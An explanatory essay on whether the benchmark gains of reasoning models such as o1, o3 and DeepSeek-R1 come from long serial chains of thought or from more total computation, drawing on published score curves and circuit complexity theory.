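# Do hard problems need long step-by-step computation? What the gains of reasoning models show

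## Reasoning models, serial depth and the two claims to be tested

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Such models have since become mainstream, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert survey of AI capabilities and risks. They beat earlier models on hard mathematics, programming and science questions, and often do better still when allowed to write more.

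That pattern could be explained in at least two ways. Perhaps some valuable questions can be answered only through a great many steps, each building on the last. Or working step by step may just be the most efficient method anyone has found so far.

### How models came to write long chains

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the layer below. This run is called a forward pass. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which has the same number of layers for a trivial question as for a research problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input adds computation within each layer but never makes the computation deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes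 a token and reads it back in, which starts another pass, so writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself on the way to an answer. Each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the chain works as scratch paper, which is very important for a transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces the routes that information can take through the network and finds that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes something down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this lets a transformer do serial computation it otherwise couldn't.

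People first got models to write chains of thought with prompts like "Let's think step by step". Reinforcement learning later made the chains much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each final result against a known solution in mathematics or test cases in programming. It rewarded answers for being correct and for putting the working and the final result in their proper places. No one graded the intermediate reasoning. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16, and made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

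The chains still grew longer during training, and the model began to check its own work and explore alternative approaches within a single answer. When the developers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, answer length and accuracy both jumped. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives a similar but far less detailed account of o1, in which the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that was not working.

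A reward for right answers reinforces whatever makes this particular model, with its particular stack of layers, answer correctly more often. Longer chains could do that without being the only way to do it, so this result does not prove that hard problems need long chains, even though the reward did not depend on length.

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes increasing each as a separate way to improve a model. Inference-time compute can be increased by generating a longer chain or by running the model many times, and the difference between these methods matters a lot here.

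### Serial depth and total work

Serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Total work is the number of steps overall, whether they run in sequence or in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines serial depth precisely by treating a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations joined by wires. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which determines how long the computation takes when every operation has its own processor.

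When a model with 100 layers writes one chain of 10,000 tokens, information can pass through all 100 layers, come out as a token and go back in at the first layer, once for each token. The longest path therefore passes through 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 layers. If the same model instead writes 100 separate chains of 100 tokens, it still produces 10,000 tokens with roughly the same total computation (the single chain takes somewhat more, because its later tokens attend to a longer text). But the longest path in each short chain passes through only 100 × 100 = 10,000 layers, and no chain can use another's results.

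The million is an upper limit on serial depth. A model that repeatedly restates the question and double-checks an easy sum writes many tokens but uses little of the depth they allow. The link between passes is also narrow, because one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry only a little over 17 bits.

A forward pass of fixed depth can still involve many sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted elementary operations instead of layers and got an upper bound of 11,662 sequential operations for a single forward pass of Google's largest Gemma 3 model. But this number hardly grows when the problem gets harder.

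Problems differ in the same way as computations. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

### What "parallel" can mean

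People who say that parallel computation could replace a long chain may have any of three quite different things in mind.

More computation may mean more width inside one forward pass. A bigger model does more work in parallel in each layer, and so does a model that processes more tokens at once. Researchers have trained models to use filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols placed before the answer. The model can process all of these tokens in parallel because they carry no intermediate results. The LessWrong post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares using filler tokens to enlarging a model's layers, and using a chain of thought to adding layers.

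Independent sampling is another matter. Here the model runs many times on the same question, with no communication between runs, and some rule picks one answer at the end. Researchers score such experiments with three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of questions that a single attempt solves.
- pass@k is the share that at least one of k attempts solves.
- Majority vote is the share solved by the most frequent of several answers.

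The gap between the last two can be huge. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving some problem on each try. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The majority vote will almost certainly be wrong, unless the wrong answers are scattered so widely that one or two correct ones can beat them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the relation as a product: the chance of a correct submission equals the chance that the pool holds a correct candidate, times the chance of choosing a correct one given that it does. The second factor is not a detail. In their programming tests, the same pools of candidates gave 376 correct submissions out of 500 when the model judged its own programs, and 453 when a simple rule kept whichever program passed the most public examples. (Much of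 the loss came from the judge returning no usable choice at all.)

Sampling also needs about ten times as many tries if the chance of success per try falls tenfold. As a result, once the easy problems are solved, each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more computation, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes.

Coordinated parallel runs share their findings. In *PaCoRe* (2026), many runs work on a problem at once, the system condenses their findings into short messages, and the next round of runs starts from those messages. With roughly two million tokens of effective computation, a small model of 8 billion parameters scored 94.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5. This is partly a success for parallelism, but the rounds happen in sequence, which adds serial depth. Ten rounds of ten runs, each 100 tokens long, again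 make 10,000 tokens, and the longest path in the 100-layer model is now 100,000 layers, ten times that of independent sampling and a tenth of the single chain's. A success for coordinated runs therefore does not show that depth was unnecessary.

### The rival claims

The necessity claim is that no system can answer valuable hard questions without great serial depth. Liu and colleagues defend a bold version of it, arguing that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They rely on the idea of inherently serial problems, which no reasonable number of processors can solve in far fewer sequential steps. They concede two large gaps in this argument. Even when a problem is inherently serial in general, a parallel method may solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or it may find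 an approximate answer that is good enough. Valuable questions could easily fall into either gap.

The cost claim is that long chains are only the cheapest known route, and that other routes would reach the same answers: a larger model that does more per pass, many short runs, or better training that lets a model skip steps. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but only about 5 million in December. This supports the cost claim because it suggests that the problems did not require most of the tokens in the earlier run, although two models with the same score may have solved different problems. But five million tokens is still a lot, and the same article grants that harder tasks often inherently require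 more steps.

Both claims can be true of different parts of one chain. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) separates the length that a task requires from overhead. The required length comes from choices that must be made in a certain order and from computation too deep for one pass. Overhead includes summarising, backtracking and repeating derivations. A different architecture could cut the overhead without changing the task, so the dispute is about how much length would remain once the overhead is gone.

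The answer matters for AI systems meant only to answer questions, because if valuable answers require long sequential search, even these systems must plan and search within a single answer. They would have to pick a subgoal, follow a line of attack, give it up and return to an earlier idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning is among the problems that low-depth computation cannot solve under widely believed conjectures, so a model would struggle to do much of it in one forward pass and would have to do it in its chain of thought. If the cost claim is right, designers could in principle get the same answers from many short runs, none with room for a long plan, though a well-coordinated group of short runs might still amount to a planner.

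A third possibility is that the gains have little to do with depth, which would undermine both sides' arguments. Reasoning models have had extra training and do more total computation per question, and either could explain a higher score.

Total computation alone looks like a poor explanation for the gains, at least for the first reasoning models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a test in which Epoch AI let GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, use up to a million tokens on graduate-level science questions, either by majority voting or by repeatedly revising its answer. It still scored far below o1-preview, the early version of o1. Revision is sequential, so GPT-4o also had extra serial depth available, which suggests that training mattered. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), split the first reasoning models' improvement into two parts and found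 that training gave a notable boost at a fixed chain length, while the ability to use chains about 30 times longer gave a much larger one. The two findings are consistent if models need training to make use of a long chain.

The case for necessity would be stronger if a longer chain kept improving accuracy after independent and coordinated runs with the same total work had levelled off, especially if the gap survived larger models and better training. Erasing the chain is a weaker test. When He and colleagues did this to open reasoning models, accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, but a model that learned to solve problems by writing out steps may fail without them even where another method exists.

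The cost claim is strengthened if a shallower computation reaches the same answers, or if chains get shorter from one generation of models to the next while scores hold. It is weakened if larger models need chains just as long. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this second result in five related models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers, the larger models could handle longer lists, but there was little sign that they needed fewer tokens for a list of the same length. But all five models had learned from the output of the same bigger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have copied its long-windedness along with its methods.

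If a reasoning model still outperforms its predecessor when its chain is no longer than the predecessor's, better training is the more likely explanation. If many independent short runs do as well as one long chain with the same total number of tokens, total work is more likely. Letting a model write more does not separate the effect of depth from that of work, because a chain 30 times longer is 30 times deeper and also takes at least 30 times more work.

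## Published scores of o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and their successors

The argument over long chains of reasoning began with score curves that OpenAI published in September 2024, and other developers soon published their own. In nearly all of these curves, the score rises as the model uses more computation per question. The extra computation comes from longer chains, more chains or, often, both, on top of extra training.

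### Mathematics

OpenAI's best-known results were on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. It has two papers of 15 problems each, with whole-number answers that are easy to mark. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average (9% according to an appendix to the announcement), while o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

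GPT-4o and o1 differ in both training and chain length, so the jump from 12% to 74% can't be attributed to either alone. o1's further rise from 74% to 93% came from changing only the number of chains and the method of choosing among them, so longer chains don't explain those 19 points. But voting doesn't generally substitute for what o1 learned, since voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%.

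*DeepSeek-R1* gives a fuller record, following a model called R1-Zero through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt, and a majority vote raised the final score to 86.7%. (The vote used 64 answers according to the paper's methods section, but 16 according to its chart label.) During training, the model's answers grew steadily to thousands of tokens, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. On another set of competition problems, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon settled at 90% or more, while accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%.

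Longer answers did not necessarily cause the higher scores, because every training step could change both how much the model wrote and how well it reasoned. The jump at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the length limit, is closer to a test of length alone. But some of that gain may have come from answers that the old limit would have cut off before they reached a result.

The finished model, R1, also wrote more on harder problems. DeepSeek tested it on 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, and it solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. "Hard" here means that R1 itself often failed, so the pattern only describes how many tokens R1 uses and leaves open whether a better method could have solved the same problems in 2,000.

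### Programming and science

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on code, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. This programming contest for school students has six problems and a maximum of 600 points. OpenAI describes the contest in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask of every problem. The system ran them on test inputs the model had generated and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants face. It earned 213 points, about the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi earned 362, just above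 the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

o1-ioi generated programs good enough for a gold medal but mostly failed to select them. In terms of the product that Yang and colleagues use, the pool held enough correct candidates, but the system lost 149 points in choosing among them. Longer chains played no part in closing that gap.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, sampling only 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. OpenAI did not split the problems into subtasks or group the programs, and o3 still scored 396 points. OpenAI's engineers noticed that o3 had learned to check its own solutions. When a fast solution was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared the two on small inputs. Some of the selection that o1-ioi had needed external steps to do now took place within a single chain of thought.

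This is probably the best sign in the early results that sequential work can replace parallel work, but the evidence is far from clean. o3 had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, and it could still make 50 submissions. Without a score for 50 randomly chosen o3 programs, it's hard to tell whether favouring the longest attempts helped at all.

Ratings on the contest site Codeforces give a rough idea of how much selecting among candidate programs helps. o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection system raised it to 2214. o3 reached 2724 without any selection.

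Mass sampling also remained in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. The method was basically the same as o1-ioi's: generate many programs, cluster them by behaviour, rank the clusters and submit in rotation. Because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, it produced each program through a separate chain of thought.

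OpenAI tested science with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With one attempt per question, GPT-4o answered 50.6% correctly and o1 answered 77.3%. Voting over 64 answers raised o1's score to only 78.0%, a gain of less than one point, compared with nine points on the AIME.

o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and 25 in chemistry, but by only 8 in biology. These uneven gains are consistent with the view that hard problems need long step-by-step computation, because physics questions often require a series of calculations, while biology questions often depend on knowing a fact. They would also be consistent with OpenAI having simply trained o1 on a lot of questions with checkable numerical answers, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

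### o3 on ARC-AGI, with six samples and with 1,024

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had managed about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles at its cheaper setting and 87.5% at its expensive one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (OpenAI had trained this o3 on most of the public practice puzzles.)

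The high-compute setting used about 170 times as much computation as the low-compute setting and scored 12 points higher because it ran more chains of reasoning, not longer ones. The low-compute setting drew 6 samples per puzzle and used 33.5 million tokens in total, while the high-compute setting drew 1,024 and used 5.7 billion. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the result doesn't show that thinking for longer improves scores, though many people took it as proof of that.

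o3 achieved most of its gain over GPT-4o with just six samples, and its chains of 56,000 tokens were long. But three months earlier, length alone had helped little on these puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview scored 21.2% on the public puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, scored 21%, although o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3.

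### Where the 2026 models stand

The original ARC-AGI puzzles now leave little room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them in July 2026 at both high and maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder second edition, maximum effort raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at six effort levels in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, its earlier reasoning stays available from one request to the next.

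| Effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, more effort raised the score a great deal, except for a dip at "low", and the total cost mostly fell. Thinking harder before each move presumably prevented wasted moves later. With o1, by contrast, every gain in score cost more.

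Keeping the earlier reasoning made an even larger difference than the effort setting did. In games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning carried over, so a good part of the longer runs must have been overhead. That favours the cost claim for those tokens, but it doesn't show that the games can be played without depth. Even at the "none" setting, the model makes a long series of moves and sees the result of each before choosing the next.

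The UK AI Security Institute has measured how scores grow with tokens across several kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it was told whether each one was right.

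On FrontierMath, increasing tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised scores by 11.7 points on average, but the test had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, rose only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens.

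These curves mix the effect of longer step-by-step computation with the effect of extra guesses, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, and a longer run had more chances to guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve on four of six benchmarks, with no significant change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the tokens needed for a given FrontierMath score fell steeply during 2025. The results may differ because Epoch AI measured tokens for a fixed overall score, while McFadyen and colleagues measured tokens per solved task. A sample of 12 problems could also easily be too small to show a real trend.

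*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Raising the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Terra lowered its score by 1.0 points, which is within the noise. But the higher setting used just 12% more tokens, which would add only a point or two even on the steepest published curves.

### Why equal gains need multiplied tokens

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of AIME accuracy against computation per question, with computation on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor. The computation axis had no numbers, but its length corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase, over which accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%.

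That works out at 30 points for each tenfold increase, or 9 points for each doubling. If 1,000 tokens give a score of 20%, then 10,000 give 50% and 100,000 give 80%. The first 30-point gain takes 9,000 extra tokens, and the next takes 90,000. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time grows.

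One natural explanation is that problems need chains of very different lengths. If one problem in a test needs 1,000 sequential tokens, the next 2,000, the next 4,000 and so on, each doubling of the token limit lets the model solve exactly one more. The score then rises in a straight line when the limit is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and the claim that hard problems need long step-by-step computation is true of every problem in the test.

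Independent guessing produces the same line. If a model solves one problem on about half of its tries, the next on a quarter, the next on an eighth, and so on, each doubling of the number of tries lets it solve about one more problem, without any chain of thought getting longer.

This happened before o1 came out, when Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 separate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's own examples. The method scored 43%, and accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. Within a day of o1's release, ARC Prize pointed out the resemblance to o1's chart and added that any brute-force search gives a similar curve. The logarithmic shape is therefore no evidence for depth, and mostly reflects how widely the problems vary in difficulty.

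### How much of the gain comes from length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much of the gains came from training and how much from longer chains of thought. This requires comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that it was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

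A plot of score against chain length, with length on a logarithmic axis, can split a reasoning model's gain over an ordinary model into a training part and a length part. The plot shows a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at several chain lengths, and the ordinary model's score at the much shorter length it normally writes. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the training part, because it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The rise along the line from there to the reasoning model's best score is the length part.

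| Benchmark | Training part | Length part | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the ordinary model's. The mock AIME figure relies on a straight line in a region where the true curve must bend because scores approach zero. Ord also tried S-shaped curves there, and the part of the gain due to training still came out smaller. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improvements other than reinforcement learning, that part would shrink further.

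The weakness of Ord's split is that it depends on the order of the two steps. Ord first trains the model and then lengthens its chains, so any gain that requires both is credited to length. If the order were reversed, the split could look very different. An ordinary model given 30 times as many tokens might still fall far short, as GPT-4o did in the test The Decoder reported, and nearly all of the improvement would then count as training. Because the two factors work together, no single division between them is the right one. Ord's numbers do show that this particular model, once trained, would lose most of its advantage if it had to keep its answers short.

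Anson Ho and Arden Berg had reached a more even split two months earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They measured improvement differently, by how many times more computation the ordinary model would have needed in its original training to match the reasoning model's score. They fitted a curve relating training computation to scores within one family of models, read off the computation that matched the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the amount the ordinary model had used. The estimate for the first reasoning models was roughly 10 times, with a plausible range from 1 to 100.

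Ho and Berg then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. About half of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) was already there with thinking off, so they credited training and longer thinking about equally. But even with extended thinking off, the newer Claude produced two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the half credited to training came from longer output. Ord's method avoids this problem by comparing the models at equal token counts. This difference in method and the change of unit are two reasons the results differ.

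Epoch AI's estimate that o1 is worth about nine times the training computation on GPQA assumes that a larger ordinary model could get the same score without the long chain of reasoning. Nobody trained those larger models, so the figure comes from extending a fitted curve. Epoch AI warns that where the implied training run is very large, it may not be feasible because there isn't enough data.

Reasoning models scored higher on most of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, but showed essentially no gain on about a tenth. The tasks that barely benefited included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Epoch AI reports that its overall capability index has also risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared, by 14 points a year at the frontier against 6 for models without reasoning. The faster rise reflects better training, longer chains of reasoning and everything else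 the companies changed.

Greenblatt objected to Ord's larger conclusion, that AI progress now depends on ever more expensive answers. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt separates using more computation on the same task from using more because the tasks are bigger. A person also takes eight times as long to do a day's work as an hour's, without needing extra thinking time to keep up. If a model costs a tenth as much as a human on both the one-hour and the eight-hour task, its efficiency hasn't changed.

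Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost. The post proposes a way to measure this but illustrates it only with invented data. A reader suggested in the comments that one could test the idea by checking whether the cost of running models grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete.

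The objection doesn't apply to Ord's three benchmarks, because their questions stayed the same while the chains got up to 30 times longer. It has more force against using the long runs of current agents as evidence that hard problems need long step-by-step computation. A big software project needs many tokens because there is a lot of code to write, and much of that code may consist of parts that don't depend on each other. But as Greenblatt notes, the whole output for a hard mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle be a single token. The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain long chains on such problems.

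### Longer chains, more chains and total work

One can compare the published curves by dividing each gain in points by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which computation increased, which gives the points gained per tenfold increase.

| System and benchmark | What increased | Increase | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 | Computation per attempt | 100× | 60 | 30 |
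| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MATH level 5 | Chain length | 30× | 28 | 19 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | Votes | 64× | 9 | 5 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | Attempts, with reranking | 1,000× | 19 | 6 |
| Early o3, ARC-AGI | Samples | 171× | 12 | 5 |
| Six models, FrontierMath | Tokens per run | 10× | 12 | 12 |
| Six models, Humanity's Last Exam | Tokens per run | 78× | 12 | 6 |
| Six models, TerminalBench | Tokens per run | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
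| Six models, HealthBench | Tokens per run | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, shows why the conversion is useful. The gain was only 1.3 points, but it came from a token budget just 1.4 times as large, and all six models' scores were still rising when it ran out.

Longer chains added 30 and 19 points per tenfold increase, compared with 5 or 6 for more samples, but this comparison is biased against sampling, which started from higher scores. o1's votes started from 74%, where only the hardest problems remained, while its curve for single attempts started from about 20%. Early o3 had likewise solved three quarters of the puzzles before the extra samples were added. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same short chain and give each the same number of additional tokens.

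None of the early curves holds total work fixed while depth varies. DeepSeek found that GPT-4o with 16 votes stayed far behind R1 despite using more tokens in total, but the two models were trained differently. McFadyen and colleagues came closer by re-analysing their runs at a fixed total budget. They found that splitting the budget among several shorter runs worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model acts in a persistent environment.

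## What complexity theory proves about problems that need many steps

Score curves and other experiments on existing models only cover methods that someone has tried, so they can't prove the necessity claim, which is about every possible method. The natural place to look for a proof is complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation problems require. It defines exactly what it means for a problem to need many sequential steps, and it has theorems about what a transformer can do with and without a chain of thought. But it is still a conjecture that some efficiently solvable problems need many sequential steps. The theory also doesn't apply neatly to mathematics, where reasoning models have improved so much.

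### Circuits, depth and width

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT to produce an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. Its width is the number of gates that can work at the same time.

A computation's size can be much larger than its depth. Suppose a million numbers have to be added. A person with a calculator does 999,999 additions, one after another. A large team could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500,000 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds, which is about the base-2 logarithm of a million. The team does the same number of additions, but the depth falls from 999,999 to 20.

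Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually require the size to be polynomial, which means at most some fixed power of n. Without that limit, depth would hardly matter, because a circuit could store a table with the answer to every input. For inputs of 300 bits, that table would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

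The classes below all have this limit on size and differ in the depth they allow. TC0 circuits may also use majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 when more than half of them are 1. NC1 and NC2 are the lowest levels of NC, which Liu and colleagues call TC. NC allows depth to grow like any fixed power of log n. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

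| Class | Depth allowed | Depth for a million input symbols, ignoring constant factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Fixed | The same as for ten symbols | Multiplying two whole numbers |
| NC1 | log n | 20 | Evaluating a logical formula |
| NC2 | (log n)² | 400 | Finding the determinant of a matrix |
| P | Any polynomial | A million or more | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem counts as inherently serial if it is in P but not in NC.

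This definition describes growth, so it can be misleading at practical input sizes. For an input of 1,000 symbols, log n is about 10, its square is about 100 and its cube is about 990. A parallel method with depth (log n)³ would therefore need almost as many steps as going through the input one symbol at a time.

### P-completeness and the circuit value problem

The circuit value problem is to find a circuit's output bit, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates one at a time, each after the gates that feed it, which takes one step per gate. Even with a polynomial number of processors working in parallel, nobody knows how to reduce the number of steps to a power of log n for every circuit, where n is the size of the input.

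A simple procedure can turn any problem in P into a circuit to evaluate, so a fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would give one for every problem in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete, and theorists have found many of them.

Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour in discrete steps. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries describes the whole system. Yet predicting the colour of one cell after n steps is P-complete, because the row can simulate any computer. Idealised billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can also simulate any computer, so predicting their positions is just as hard.

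Even if P-complete problems are inherently serial, they may not need every step to be done in sequence. The definition of "inherently serial" rules out a depth of (log n)² but allows a depth of √n. A problem would still meet the definition if a parallel method cut a million sequential steps to a thousand, and theorists know P-complete problems that allow large speed-ups of this kind. A chain of thought a thousand times shorter would strongly support the cost claim without contradicting anything in complexity theory.

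### Transformers with and without a chain of thought

A transformer that has to answer immediately uses the same number of layers however long the question is. Within a layer, each position in the text compares itself with other positions, takes a weighted average of their contents and does more arithmetic. These steps only require multiplying numbers and adding up long lists of them. Circuits of fixed depth built from majority gates can do both, because majority gates can count, as long as the numbers don't have too many digits. Since the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole transformer is deeper than the circuit for one layer, but its depth is still fixed.

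William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this argument in 2023, proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers in one pass, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n. Making the model wider doesn't help as long as the width stays polynomial. Liu and colleagues note that similar limits hold for state-space models such as Mamba. These models seem to read text one token at a time, but a computer can rearrange their arithmetic and run it in parallel.

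A chain of thought removes this limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing on the order of T tokens. The model writes the value of each gate in order. For each one, it reads the tokens holding the gate's inputs and applies AND, OR or NOT, which takes only a few layers. With polynomially many tokens it can solve the circuit value problem, and therefore every problem in P.

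Merrill and Sabharwal reached the same class in a different way, using the chain to record the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also showed that a chain whose length grows only like log n adds little power. With polynomially many tokens, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. It can't solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can run the whole model in polynomial time.

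These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also don't show that the chain has to be as long as the one in the proof. The construction of Li and colleagues uses a token for every gate, even when gates could be computed in parallel. Adding a million numbers this way would take at least a million tokens, although adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, has a depth of only 20. T therefore measures total work, which may be far larger than the depth the problem needs.

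A fixed-depth transformer probably also fails on problems much easier than P-complete ones. One example is working out the final order of five cups after n shuffles. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a model can keep combining them in pairs and finish in log n rounds, which is 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. Liu and colleagues describe such problems as serial only in a weaker, logarithmic sense. A longer list may need only a few more layers.

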